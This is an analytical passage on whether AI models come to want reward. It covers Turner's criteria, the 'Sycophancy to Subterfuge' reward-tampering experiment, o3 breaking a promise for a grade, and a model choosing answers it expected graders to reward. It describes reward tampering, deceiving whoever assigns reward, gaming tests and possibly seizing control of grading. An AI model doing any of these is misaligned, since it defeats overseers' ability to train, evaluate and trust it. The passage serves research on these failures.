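Turner has proposed a demanding standard for showing that a model wants reward. When the model can either get more reward or do the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward in more than 70% of cases, across many kinds of task. It would have to act on the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. The behaviour would also have to arise from ordinary training, not from instructions or demonstrations. This standard would exclude almost every known case of reward hacking, since models usually find an unintended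 way to pass a test without interfering with the reward process.

He cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment, "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", as evidence for his view. Researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to game its tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, even after training that encouraged tampering. But it was less capable than the models of 2026 and was trained with much less reinforcement learning.

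The standard may also be too strict in one respect. The late o3 model broke its promise for the sake of a grade without tampering with anything. Whether it wanted the grade for its own sake makes little difference to the supervisor until the grader is gone or can no longer affect the model. A model that sought approval only to protect another aim would then have no reason to keep seeking it, while one that valued approval itself might look for another source or try to take control of the grading.

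That suggests an experiment in which a model believes that a score will have no effect on its training, its release or anything else it might care about, and then has to give something up to raise the score. It is hard to make the model believe this. When Højmark and colleagues stated a conflict between graders and users in the prompt, one model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that answer.
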